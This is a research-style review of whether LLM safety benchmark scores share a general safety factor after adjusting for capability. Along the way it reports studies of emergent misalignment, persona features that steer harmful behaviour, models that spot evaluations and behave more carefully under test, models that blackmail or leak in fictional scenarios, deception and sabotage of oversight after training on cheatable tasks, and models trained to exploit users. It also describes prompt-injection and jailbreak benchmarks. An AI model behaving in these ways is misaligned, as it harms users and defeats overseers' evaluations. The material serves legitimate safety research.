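None of these raw correlations shows whether a general safety factor remains after adjusting for capability. Capability can hide a positive relation between two scores, as it did with TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and it might also be hiding one between refusal strictness and truthfulness, whose raw correlation is 0.01. The next table applies the partial correlation formula to that figure. The two columns use Ren and colleagues' capability correlations for TruthfulQA, 0.33 for free-form truthfulness and 0.81 for multiple choice. The free-form figure is the closer match because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored written answers. For refusal strictness, the nearest available figure is −0.18, the capability correlation for plain harmful requests, and the other rows show how the result changes with different values.

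| Capability correlation of refusal strictness | Partial correlation if truthfulness is at 0.33 | Partial correlation if truthfulness is at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | +0.16 | +0.62 |
| −0.18 | +0.07 | +0.27 |
| 0 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| +0.40 | −0.14 | −0.58 |

Adjusting for capability could reveal a positive relation, but a strong one would require capability to have large and opposite effects on the two scores. For the partial correlation to be 0.3 when the raw correlation is zero, the scores would need correlations with capability of about +0.48 and −0.48. With the most plausible figures, refusal strictness and truthfulness stay nearly unrelated after adjustment. If more capable models now refuse more harmful requests, as they did in the small panel of *XL-SafetyBench*, the adjusted relation would be negative.

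Other results would probably remain after adjusting for capability. If refusal strictness correlates with capability at −0.18, its partial correlation with contextual harm must be at least 0.63, however contextual harm correlates with capability. Even if refusal strictness correlated with capability at 0.47, the minimum would be 0.51. This is good evidence that something besides capability connects the two factors. But both consist largely of tests of whether a model declines risky requests, so a narrow refusal factor would explain the connection as well as a general safety factor would.

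The correlation of −0.56 between AHB and TruthfulQA is a harder problem for a general safety factor, which predicts a positive value. Controlling for capability only changes it to −0.51, using capability correlations of 0.33 for truthfulness and −0.31 for resistance to human-written jailbreaks. Using Ren and colleagues' capability correlations for base models, +0.70 and −0.79, would bring it to −0.02, but the 134 models are all chat models. The result rests on one measure of each property, and a different scoring method for TruthfulQA might change it.

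Capability is also unlikely to explain the opposition between refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues' results imply that OR-Bench's over-refusal score had an average correlation of at most 0.48, in either direction, with the benchmarks for each capability concept they compared it with. For capability to explain all of the −0.42 correlation, refusal would then need a correlation with capability of about 0.88 in the opposite direction, far stronger than any Ren and colleagues found for refusals in chat models.

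Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant general ability may drive performance on many of their benchmarks, and propose removing the first principal component of the correlations among all the benchmarks from every score. Most of the benchmarks test safety, so it would be better to calculate that component from the capability benchmarks alone, after moving TruthfulQA out of the knowledge category.

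Their public data would allow most of the test needed to answer this question. The panel includes TruthfulQA, several harmlessness tests and a jailbreak test. It has no calibration benchmark, but Desai and colleagues recorded the probabilities that models gave to each option on multiple-choice questions, and an analyst with access to these could calculate calibration. The main limit would be the number of models. If all 53 were independent, a partial correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.53. The true interval would be wider because the models come from only 31 families.

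## Correlations between safety scores after adjusting for capability

The closest available test of whether a general safety factor remains is *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Five independent researchers ran several safety tests on up to 22 models from nine developers, measured capability separately, and correlated the safety scores with one another after adjusting for capability. The tests cover harmlessness and resistance to attack, but not truthfulness or calibration.

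### The benchmarks and the adjustment

The audit compares four published agent-safety benchmarks with two further safety tests, which the researchers call outcomes.

| Measure | What it tests | What earns a high score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Judging records of what other agents did | Recognizing harmless records as harmless (specificity) | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Handling tool output in which an attacker has planted instructions | Not following the planted instructions | 22 |
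| AgentHarm | Responding to 44 harmful tasks that require tools | Completing little of each task | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Handling planted instructions in a simulated workplace | Not following them | 5 |
| Outcome: avoiding blackmail and leaks | Making 100 decisions in fictional scenarios | Neither blackmailing anyone nor leaking information | 21 |
| Outcome: jailbreak safety | Responding to 50 forbidden prompts inside three published jailbreak templates | Not giving harmful help | 22 |

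AgentDojo has too few models for a useful correlation, so the main results concern the other three benchmarks.

R-Judge's official score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The researchers therefore used specificity for most comparisons. But a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score on that measure, so specificity is an odd measure of safety on its own.

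The researchers measured capability by giving every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions and averaging the two standardized scores. This score included no safety benchmarks, so adjusting for it doesn't force the safety residuals towards a negative correlation. They calculated the partial correlations on ranks.

### Six adjusted correlations

The table shows how each benchmark correlates with each outcome after adjusting for capability. The intervals come from resampling developers, and the p-values from randomly shuffling the residuals.

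| Benchmark | Outcome | Adjusted correlation | 95% interval | p | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Jailbreak safety | +0.72 | +0.17 to +0.97 | 0.0005 | 19 |
| InjecAgent | Jailbreak safety | +0.21 | −0.36 to +0.67 | 0.35 | 21 |
| R-Judge specificity | Jailbreak safety | −0.11 | −0.73 to +0.56 | 0.63 | 20 |
| AgentHarm | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | +0.13 | −0.39 to +0.59 | 0.60 | 19 |
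| InjecAgent | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | +0.28 | −0.30 to +0.57 | 0.21 | 21 |
| R-Judge specificity | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | +0.37 | −0.16 to +0.74 | 0.11 | 20 |

Five of the six correlations are positive, and the average is 0.27. This is at most weak support for a general safety factor, because at least five would be positive 11% of the time if the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety is clearly above zero.

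AgentHarm and the jailbreak test measure nearly the same behaviour, whether a model helps with harmful requests, although AgentHarm gives the model tools and the jailbreak test asks for text. The researchers therefore treat the +0.72 correlation as a sign that two tests of harmful compliance agree, rather than as evidence of general safety.

The agreement seems real. It appeared with each of the three jailbreak templates, with correlations from +0.44 to +0.70. Leftover capability is an unlikely cause, because jailbreak safety barely correlated with the capability score (+0.08). The correlation also stayed at +0.67 when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate. The AgentHarm score counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incapable agent can score well, whereas the refusal rate counts only refusals.

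A general readiness to refuse could also produce the +0.72 correlation. XSTest provides a check because it includes harmless prompts that look harmful. If AgentHarm mainly rewarded models for refusing everything, the models that scored safest on it should also have refused more of these harmless prompts. After adjusting for capability, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and answering harmless prompts was +0.01 among 17 models. This check is weak because most of the models hardly differed in how often they refused harmless prompts. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% and o3-mini 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%.

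The five correlations other than the AgentHarm–jailbreak pair average 0.18. The largest, between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks, depends on how R-Judge is scored. It is +0.37 with specificity but +0.04 on the same 20 models with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records. Using balanced accuracy in both R-Judge pairs lowers the average of the five to 0.09.

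Noise in the outcomes probably weakens the measured correlations only slightly. Scores on the blackmail and leaking halves of that test correlate only moderately, so the combined score has an estimated reliability of 0.70. Noise of that size shrinks a correlation to about 84% of its true value, so correcting for it would raise the AgentHarm correlation only from +0.13 to about +0.15.

The audit does not report adjusted correlations among the three benchmarks, but its published scores for 18 models allow rough estimates, with developer-reported GPQA results as the capability measure. The adjusted correlations are about +0.29 for R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent (+0.39 unadjusted), −0.05 for R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm (+0.02 unadjusted), and −0.27 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm (−0.23 unadjusted), so adjustment changes little here. Adding these three pairs to the five above gives an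 average of about 0.11 across eight pairs that test different behaviours.

### One factor or several

If a single safety factor produced all of these correlations, each would equal the product of two loadings. That gives a simple check with four of the measures. Multiplying the AgentHarm–jailbreak correlation by the InjecAgent–blackmail correlation should give the same result as multiplying the AgentHarm–blackmail correlation by the InjecAgent–jailbreak correlation, because both products contain the same four loadings. The actual products are:

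0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20

0.13 × 0.21 = 0.03

The mismatch suggests that AgentHarm and the jailbreak test share a narrow factor, though chance could produce a gap this large with about 20 models. In a similar comparison, the researchers found that AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak safety was 0.59 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The interval for that difference ran from 0.07 to 1.10 when they resampled models, but started at 0.00 when they resampled developers.

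The audit's parallel analysis did not test for a factor among the residuals, because the researchers ran it on unadjusted scores and included MMLU and GPQA. It kept no factor when they used ranks, but with 18 models and three safety scores, it could have found only a very strong one. On the largest component, R-Judge, InjecAgent and the two capability tests had loadings of the same sign, and AgentHarm had the opposite sign. When the researchers removed Meta's models, AgentHarm's sign matched the others.

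### How much the results depend on the panel

The five weak correlations in the table are not good evidence against a remaining general safety factor, because the study included only 18 models. With that sample, it had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for an 80% chance. The study would usually miss a general safety factor that produced residual correlations of 0.2 or 0.3.

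Small panels can also suggest relations that do not exist. The early trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety (−0.64 among seven models, +0.02 among 18) seemed plausible, since a cautious model might refuse harmful tasks but also see danger in harmless behaviour. Even the +0.02 is unstable, because leaving out a single developer moved it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. (These correlations are unadjusted, but an adjusted correlation from seven models would be at least as unreliable.)

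The adjusted correlation between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks also shrank as more models were included. It was +0.41 on the 18 models that had completed all three benchmarks, +0.37 on all 20 eligible models, and +0.23 after the researchers added five newer ones. They had decided beforehand to stop pursuing this correlation if it fell below 0.30, so they stopped. They describe all the analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results and their written plans have no independent timestamps.

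### Developer differences among 41 models

The researchers later expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 developers. The additional models took the capability tests and the two outcome tests, but not AgentHarm or InjecAgent, and few of them took R-Judge. The larger panel therefore shows how the outcomes relate to capability and to developers, but it doesn't make the six correlations more precise.

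In the larger panel, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks rose from −0.44 to −0.16, and its correlation with jailbreak safety rose from +0.08 to +0.34. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. More capable models tended to be safer on both tests among OpenAI's eight models (+0.59 and +0.64), but less safe on both among Mistral's four (−1.00 and −0.40).

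After adjustment for capability, differences between developers still accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in jailbreak safety. Leaving out one developer at a time gave ranges of 27% to 39% for the first and 41% to 69% for the second, so these differences do not depend on any single company.

The capability score is a poor predictor of safety here. For example, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly equal capability scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks 99%, 70% and 19% of the time, respectively. The capability score leaves out agent skills, so the three models may be less alike than it suggests, but a gap of 80 percentage points is hard to attribute to skill alone.

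If the same developers do well on both outcomes, the residuals of the two will correlate across the panel. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3 fit that pattern, since each did poorly on both tests. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and had the lowest jailbreak safety score, 0.09 out of 1. But the audit doesn't report an adjusted correlation between the two outcomes, even though 40 models have both scores. That correlation would be more informative than any of the six in the table, because the two tests measure different behaviours and the panel is twice as large. With 40 independent models, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.44.

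### Low agreement among newer models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 12 newer models on four benchmarks, without adjusting for capability. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

Kendall's W measures how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agree, and is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed less than random rankings usually do. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had the lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, at 12%, but followed the attacker's instructions in every AgentDojo test. The strongest rank correlation between two benchmarks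 was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to this comparison, because 10 of the 11 models had an attack success rate of zero. The AgentDojo scores are a bigger concern, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every planted instruction in AgentDojo but none in InjecAgent, even though both benchmarks test the same weakness. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result genuine because models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces.

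That consistency does not rule out a scoring error, since the workplaces would also agree if every score were reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If a high security score in their data meant a successful attack, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the conclusion depends heavily on whether it did. Recalculating W from the published scores, with a correction for ties, gives 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56, which would be statistically significant agreement.

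Even if the safety scores are accurate, low agreement between them before adjusting for capability does not rule out a general safety factor, because differences in capability could mask it. Li and colleagues recommend reporting future benchmarks' correlations with capability tests and comparing safety between models that are equally good at harmless tasks.

### One factor across 37 behaviours

The best evidence for a general safety factor comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios that put the model under pressure. In one, a user claims business expertise to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours related to honesty, harmful requests, manipulation, resistance to attack, acceptance of human oversight and scheming.

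The average correlation between pairs of behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second, and parallel analysis kept only the first. Scores on that component correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index among the 19 models that had both. Capability could therefore account for about half of the variation in those scores.

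Petrova and Burden did not adjust the individual behaviours for capability, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what would remain. Suppose every pair of behaviours correlates at 0.54, and capability affects the behaviours only through the common factor. Each behaviour then correlates with the factor at 0.74 and with capability at 0.74 × 0.72 = 0.53. The partial correlation between any two behaviours is:

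(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) = 0.36

Sampling error in the 0.72 alone gives the estimate of 0.36 a range of about 0.19 to 0.50. If the capability index had a reliability of 0.8, the estimate would fall to 0.29. So a moderate shared component would probably remain after the adjustment, clearly larger than the average of 0.11 across pairs of different behaviours in *Safety, or Just Capability?*.

Shared methods may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In Petrova and Burden's study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored every behaviour on the same five-point scale, and the same software generated many of the scenarios. The same measurement bias could therefore affect the scores for all 37 behaviours. The audit's tests came from different research groups and used different formats and scoring rules, so they share less of such bias.

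Petrova and Burden compared the judge with people on 50 scenarios, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score, so they are unlikely to mostly reflect bias. However, the judge and the human raters rarely identified the same faults in a response, even when their scores were close. The comparison did not test whether the correlations between behaviours would be as high if people had done all the scoring.

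Some of the 37 behaviours, such as expressing appropriate uncertainty, are close to calibration or truthfulness, but a judge's rating of how a model handles uncertainty is different from comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. No published study appears to report a capability-adjusted correlation between a standard measure of calibration or truthfulness and another safety score, or a capability-adjusted analysis of the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested.

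## What a remaining shared factor could consist of

Suppose a large study measured capability well, removed it, and still found that the residuals for truthfulness, calibration, harmlessness and robustness correlated at about 0.3. At least four things could produce that result. Models could differ in a disposition that affects all four properties. They could differ in how readily they refuse requests. Some developers could do more safety training of every kind than others. Or the correlation could come from the tests, because they share a scoring method or some models recognize test conditions.

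If a single disposition causes the correlation, strengthening it should improve all four properties. If the cause is developers' overall effort, a good score on one test still predicts good scores on the others, but improving one property would not improve the others. If the tests themselves produce the correlation, it is weak evidence of how models behave outside them. All four explanations could be partly true.

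### A common disposition inside the model

If models have a common disposition, changing it in one model should shift many safety scores at once, including those that do not depend on refusals, while leaving capability roughly unchanged. Researchers can check this by altering a single starting model, which holds size, developer and original training data constant.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the flawed code was presented as material for a security course, so the code alone was not the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of harmful answers in the original experiment as only 20% on eight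 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Of the 2.1 million features, they tested each of the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. Strengthening the feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

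Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They adjusted single features and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The same method returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

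Nadaf looked for the disposition before any harmful training. He ran identical answers through one 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. He derived a small set of directions from the difference in the model's internal activity. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the drop to 0.0% may be partly due to the fine-tuning having failed.

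These experiments mostly report one misalignment rate over a mixture of questions, which does not show how many separate properties changed. They also tend to check that answers are coherent, which is a much weaker test than checking that capability is unchanged. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with both problems. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 models, and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data and trained a comparison model on a benign version of each dataset.

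The table gives the average changes. A value of 0 means no change from the starting model, and 1 means the worst possible rate, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5.

| Behaviour | After harmful data | After benign version |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| Discrimination | +0.24 | −0.01 |
| Anti-human sentiment | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | +0.21 | 0.00 |
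| Dangerous content | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | +0.04 | −0.02 |

All eight behaviours got worse. Two of them overlap with the properties at issue here, but none is calibration. The hallucination set includes TruthfulQA questions, on which the average change was 0.30. The dangerous-content set includes two groups of HarmBench requests, on which the average changes were 0.17 and 0.07.

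Loss of capability explains little of this. On tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, the harmful data lowered scores by 1.36 percentage points on average, and the benign data raised them by 0.14. For the four behaviours that involve a correct answer, changes in behaviour correlated only weakly with changes in capability (−0.27 to −0.04). Ministral-3-14B is a possible exception, because it had the largest increase in bad behaviour and also lost 6.7 points of capability.

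Domingues and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the changes. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours loaded on it in the same direction. The component partly measures how strongly the training affected each model, so it is weaker evidence for a common disposition than it looks. They had first subtracted each dataset's average, so most of the remaining variation was between the eight starting models. Ministral-3-14B changed a lot on nearly every behaviour, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. If the same training alters one model's weights more effectively than another's, every behaviour will shift more in that model.

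Some evidence also suggests more than one disposition. The second component in that analysis was almost entirely deception, and the third was almost entirely help with weapons. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on coding tasks it could cheat on became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens some features, and that restoring certain ones realigned the model. If these features controlled a single disposition, weakening them would also cause misalignment, but many of those that best realigned the model had only a limited ability to do so.

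Misaligned models don't always have a consistent character either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Two models with similar harmlessness scores could therefore differ a great deal in how accurately they describe themselves.

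The reverse experiment removes safety training from a model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared safety-trained models with versions of the same size in which the internal direction that produces refusals had been disabled. The original almost always scored as safer. On Petri, an auditing tool that rates conversations on 38 scales, the change affected scores on ten. Several of the ten scales measure overall impressions, such as how concerning a conversation was, so the result is not evidence about ten separate properties. Because the change targeted refusals directly, the result is also as relevant to refusal strictness as to any broader disposition.

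### One lever in a model is not a factor across models

Alcohol worsens a person's balance, memory and reaction time together, but it can't explain why sober people with poor balance might also have poor memories, because sober people don't differ in how much alcohol they have drunk. Similarly, researchers may find something they can adjust within a model that changes many of its safety scores together. If released models all have about the same amount of it, it won't explain why those scores correlate across models.

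Suppose that moving the lever by one unit changes two safety scores by 10 points each, so an experiment that moves it by 5 units changes both by 50 points. Suppose also that the lever's standard deviation across released models is only 0.2 units, which contributes a standard deviation of 2 points to each score, and that each score has a total standard deviation of 10 points after adjustment for capability. The lever then makes the two scores correlate at (2/10)² = 0.04 across models, so the factor would be close to undetectable despite the lever's large effect in the experiment.

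Two behaviours that a single intervention worsens together can still vary in opposite directions across models. In Domingues and colleagues' study, harmful training raised both sycophancy and deception on average. But across the eight models before that training, the published rates of sycophancy and deception correlate at about −0.87. Gemma-3-4B was the most sycophantic, at 48%, and had one of the lowest rates of deception, at 41%. Gemma-4-31B was the least sycophantic, at 6%, and the most deceptive, at 70%. Eight models from four developers are a tiny sample, and nobody has removed capability from this correlation. Capability could account for much of it if more capable models resist users' opinions better but follow instructions to mislead more readily.

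In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) test more directly whether benchmark scores reflect a disposition that also appears outside the benchmarks. They trained 11 of the chat models that Ren and colleagues had scored, using simulated users' satisfaction as the reward. Half the users were easy to exploit because they were happiest with advice that would harm them or flatter their views. They measured how much worse each model treated these users than the others.

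If the benchmarks measured a common disposition, models with safer scores should have exploited users less in all three settings: as a life coach, a general adviser and a chatbot for political questions. Most scores did not predict this. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, correlated with exploitation at −0.09, +0.07 and +0.21. The effect of model size also changed direction, with larger models exploiting users less as life coaches (−0.84) but more as general advisers (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

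Avoiding sycophancy was the main exception. Models that scored well on it exploited users less as general advisers (a correlation of −0.87). However, more capable models exploited users more in that setting (+0.90), and less capable models also tend to be less sycophantic. After controlling for capability, the partial correlation is still −0.83 if capability and avoiding sycophancy correlate at −0.67, as they did in Ren and colleagues' full panel, but only −0.32 if they correlate at −0.90 among these 11 models. The panel is too small to determine which estimate is closer.

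Eshuijs and colleagues measured behaviour after further training, whereas a safety factor describes models before that training. A model could have a safe disposition that training easily overrides. But the results give little reason to expect a single trait that would make the same models safer in every setting.

### Refusal strictness

Under the second explanation, a model could place each request on an internal scale of harmfulness and refuse those above some threshold, without having any broad disposition. Signal-detection theory distinguishes two quantities in such decisions. Separation is how far apart harmful and harmless requests are on the scale, and the threshold is the point at which the model starts refusing.

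Suppose apparent harmfulness averages 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The first two rows of the table differ only in the threshold. The third row shows a model that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

| Separation | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 84% |
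| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 93% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the harmlessness score by nine points without making the model better at recognizing harm. A test with only harmful requests cannot distinguish the second model from the third.

A lower threshold also raises jailbreak robustness scores. If a jailbreak lowers the average apparent harmfulness of harmful requests from 2 to 1, the model with a threshold of 1.0 refuses 50% of them and the one with a threshold of 0.5 refuses 69%. Harmlessness and jailbreak robustness will therefore correlate across models with different thresholds. Some truthfulness tests would also correlate with them if they count a refusal to answer as truthful.

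This explanation makes a clear prediction. Scores for answering harmless requests should load on the factor in the opposite direction, as they did in the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The two rates also allow an analyst to estimate separation, using z for the function that converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution:

separation = z(harmful requests refused) − z(harmless requests refused)

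In the second row of the table, the estimated separation is z(0.93) − z(0.31) = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same as in the first row. An analyst could replace the usual harmlessness score with this separation and check whether the correlations with truthfulness and calibration remain. If they vanish, strictness accounted for them.

The method needs harmful and harmless requests of comparable difficulty, and it works badly when a model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing. For example, if a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99%, the estimated separation increases by 0.76, even though the difference may come from one or two answers.

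Models probably differ in separation as well as strictness. Desai and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.42 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. When two standardized scores have that correlation, 71% of their combined variance lies along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, which fits differences in strictness. The other 29% lies along the direction in which both rise, which fits differences in separation, though some of each share is noise.

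Whether refusals affect a safety score depends on how the test is scored. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models with two classifiers, one that detects compliance with unsafe requests and one that detects harmful content. The two measures did not agree well. If a model answers a dangerous question with a warning and general information, the first classifier would treat the answer as compliance and the second would treat it as safe. A shared factor that appears in refusal scores but disappears when evaluators judge only the content probably reflects models' tendency to refuse.

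Strictness is a good candidate for explaining a narrow factor, but it cannot easily explain one that covers all four properties unless refusals affected how the other tests were scored. Strictness would not obviously improve calibration, and the refusal and truthfulness factors in the largest analysis were almost uncorrelated.

### Developer effort and shared training recipes

A company that spends heavily on safety is likely to work on jailbreaks, false claims and harmful answers at the same time, perhaps with separate teams and data. Its models will then do well on tests of all three, even if progress on one has no effect on the others.

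A remaining shared factor could plausibly consist of differences between developers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that, after adjusting for capability, these differences account for 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 57% of the variation in jailbreak safety. If developers' averages on the two tests correlated perfectly and nothing else linked the scores, the scores would correlate at √(0.34 × 0.57) = 0.44. If the averages correlated at only 0.5, the scores would correlate at 0.22, about the size of residual correlation that a general safety factor might produce.

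The factor should shrink or disappear when an analyst compares models from the same developer. But the developer may be too broad a group, because Domingues and colleagues' starting models suggest that models built with the same recipe resemble each other most. The 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 had deception rates of 41% and 40%, and the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 had rates of 56% and 57%. The later Gemma 4 had a deception rate of 70%, and its sycophancy rate was 6%, compared with 48% and 38% for the two Gemma 3 models.

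Subtracting Google's average from all three Gemma models would leave the difference between generations in the residuals. Comparing models within a generation would be better, but most developers release only a few models per generation. Those models may also differ so little in safety training that no correlation could appear.

Even if the factor vanished within generations, there could still be a common disposition. A developer's recipe could work by instilling that disposition to about the same degree in all models built with the recipe. Separating the two explanations requires training for one property alone and seeing whether the others change.

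Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that good training in one area can improve behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred benign examples restored alignment in a misaligned model, even when the examples were unrelated to alignment. But those models had only recently learned to misbehave, and undoing that training may be much easier than making an ordinary model safer. It would be more informative to train a released model only to admit uncertainty and check whether it also became harder to jailbreak.

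### Scoring methods and test recognition

The fourth explanation is that the factor comes from the tests themselves. An AI judge that favours a certain style, for example, would produce positive residual correlations among all the benchmarks it scored. Desai and colleagues found that shared formats and scoring make benchmarks correlate, although their data could not cleanly separate judged tests from refusal tests.

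Gautam and colleagues studied tests in which one AI model questions the model under test and another grades the conversation. They estimated how much of the variation in scores each of the three models explained after accounting for the other two. The shares were 52% for the model under test, 28% for the questioner and 25% for the judge. (These partial shares need not add up to 100%.) With the strongest questioner, all the safety-trained models did badly and the differences between them nearly disappeared. A panel of models scored that way could show no safety factor because the test was too hard to reveal one.

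Judges can also rate a model as unsafe because it lacks capability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice questions, and some then answered requests for dangerous information with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Other tests count an incoherent reply as safe because it contains nothing harmful. If several benchmarks in a study used the same classifier, the weakest models would score badly on all of them, and a linear adjustment for capability might not remove the pattern.

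Changing the judge is a simple check, and it does not always make much difference. Domingues and colleagues had two judges from different developers score every coherent answer. For each of the eight models, the judges' estimates of how much the model had changed differed by less than 0.03. A shared preference could still affect both judges, because they used the same scoring instructions.

The shared factor could also be test recognition, though this is harder to check. A model that behaves more carefully whenever a prompt looks like a test will do well on many safety benchmarks, even if it is less careful in ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that telling models about an evaluation and asking for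 maximum caution sharply increased refusals. Because the instruction did both, the result doesn't show how much knowing about the evaluation contributed, and models that merely suspect a test may not react the same way.

Capable models are probably better at recognizing tests, so adjusting for capability should remove some of this effect. The rest would depend on whether a model's training taught it to respond to signs of a test. Emergent misalignment is an example of behaviour that depends on such cues. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that after several kinds of treatment, misaligned models no longer showed the problem on general evaluations but still showed it on prompts that resembled the original training data. Such a model could do well across a battery of safety tests and still be dangerous in situations the tests left out.

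If the shared factor comes from models recognizing tests, it should weaken when the tests look like ordinary use, and it should be strongest in models that most often identify tests correctly. Making a test more natural usually changes its content and difficulty too, so researchers would need matched versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. Gautam and colleagues did not attempt this, and they turned off the Petri features designed to make tests less recognizable.

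### Correlations without a single cause

Psychologists have argued for decades about what a general factor means, and some of those arguments apply directly to benchmarks. The oldest is in Thomson's *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916). He showed that if each test draws on a random selection of many small, independent abilities, the tests can correlate in the same pattern that a general factor would produce. Two tests that share many of these abilities will correlate.

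Suppose safety training gives models thousands of separate habits, and models differ independently in how well they learned each one. If two benchmarks each depend on a random half of the habits, about half of the habits behind one also affect the other, and the two scores correlate at about 0.5. For benchmarks that depend on random fractions p and q of the habits, the expected correlation is √p × √q. A one-factor model with loadings of √p and √q predicts the same correlation, so no analysis of the correlations could distinguish a single factor from many overlapping habits. But with separate habits, no single trait would affect every score, and training one habit would improve only the benchmarks that depend on it.

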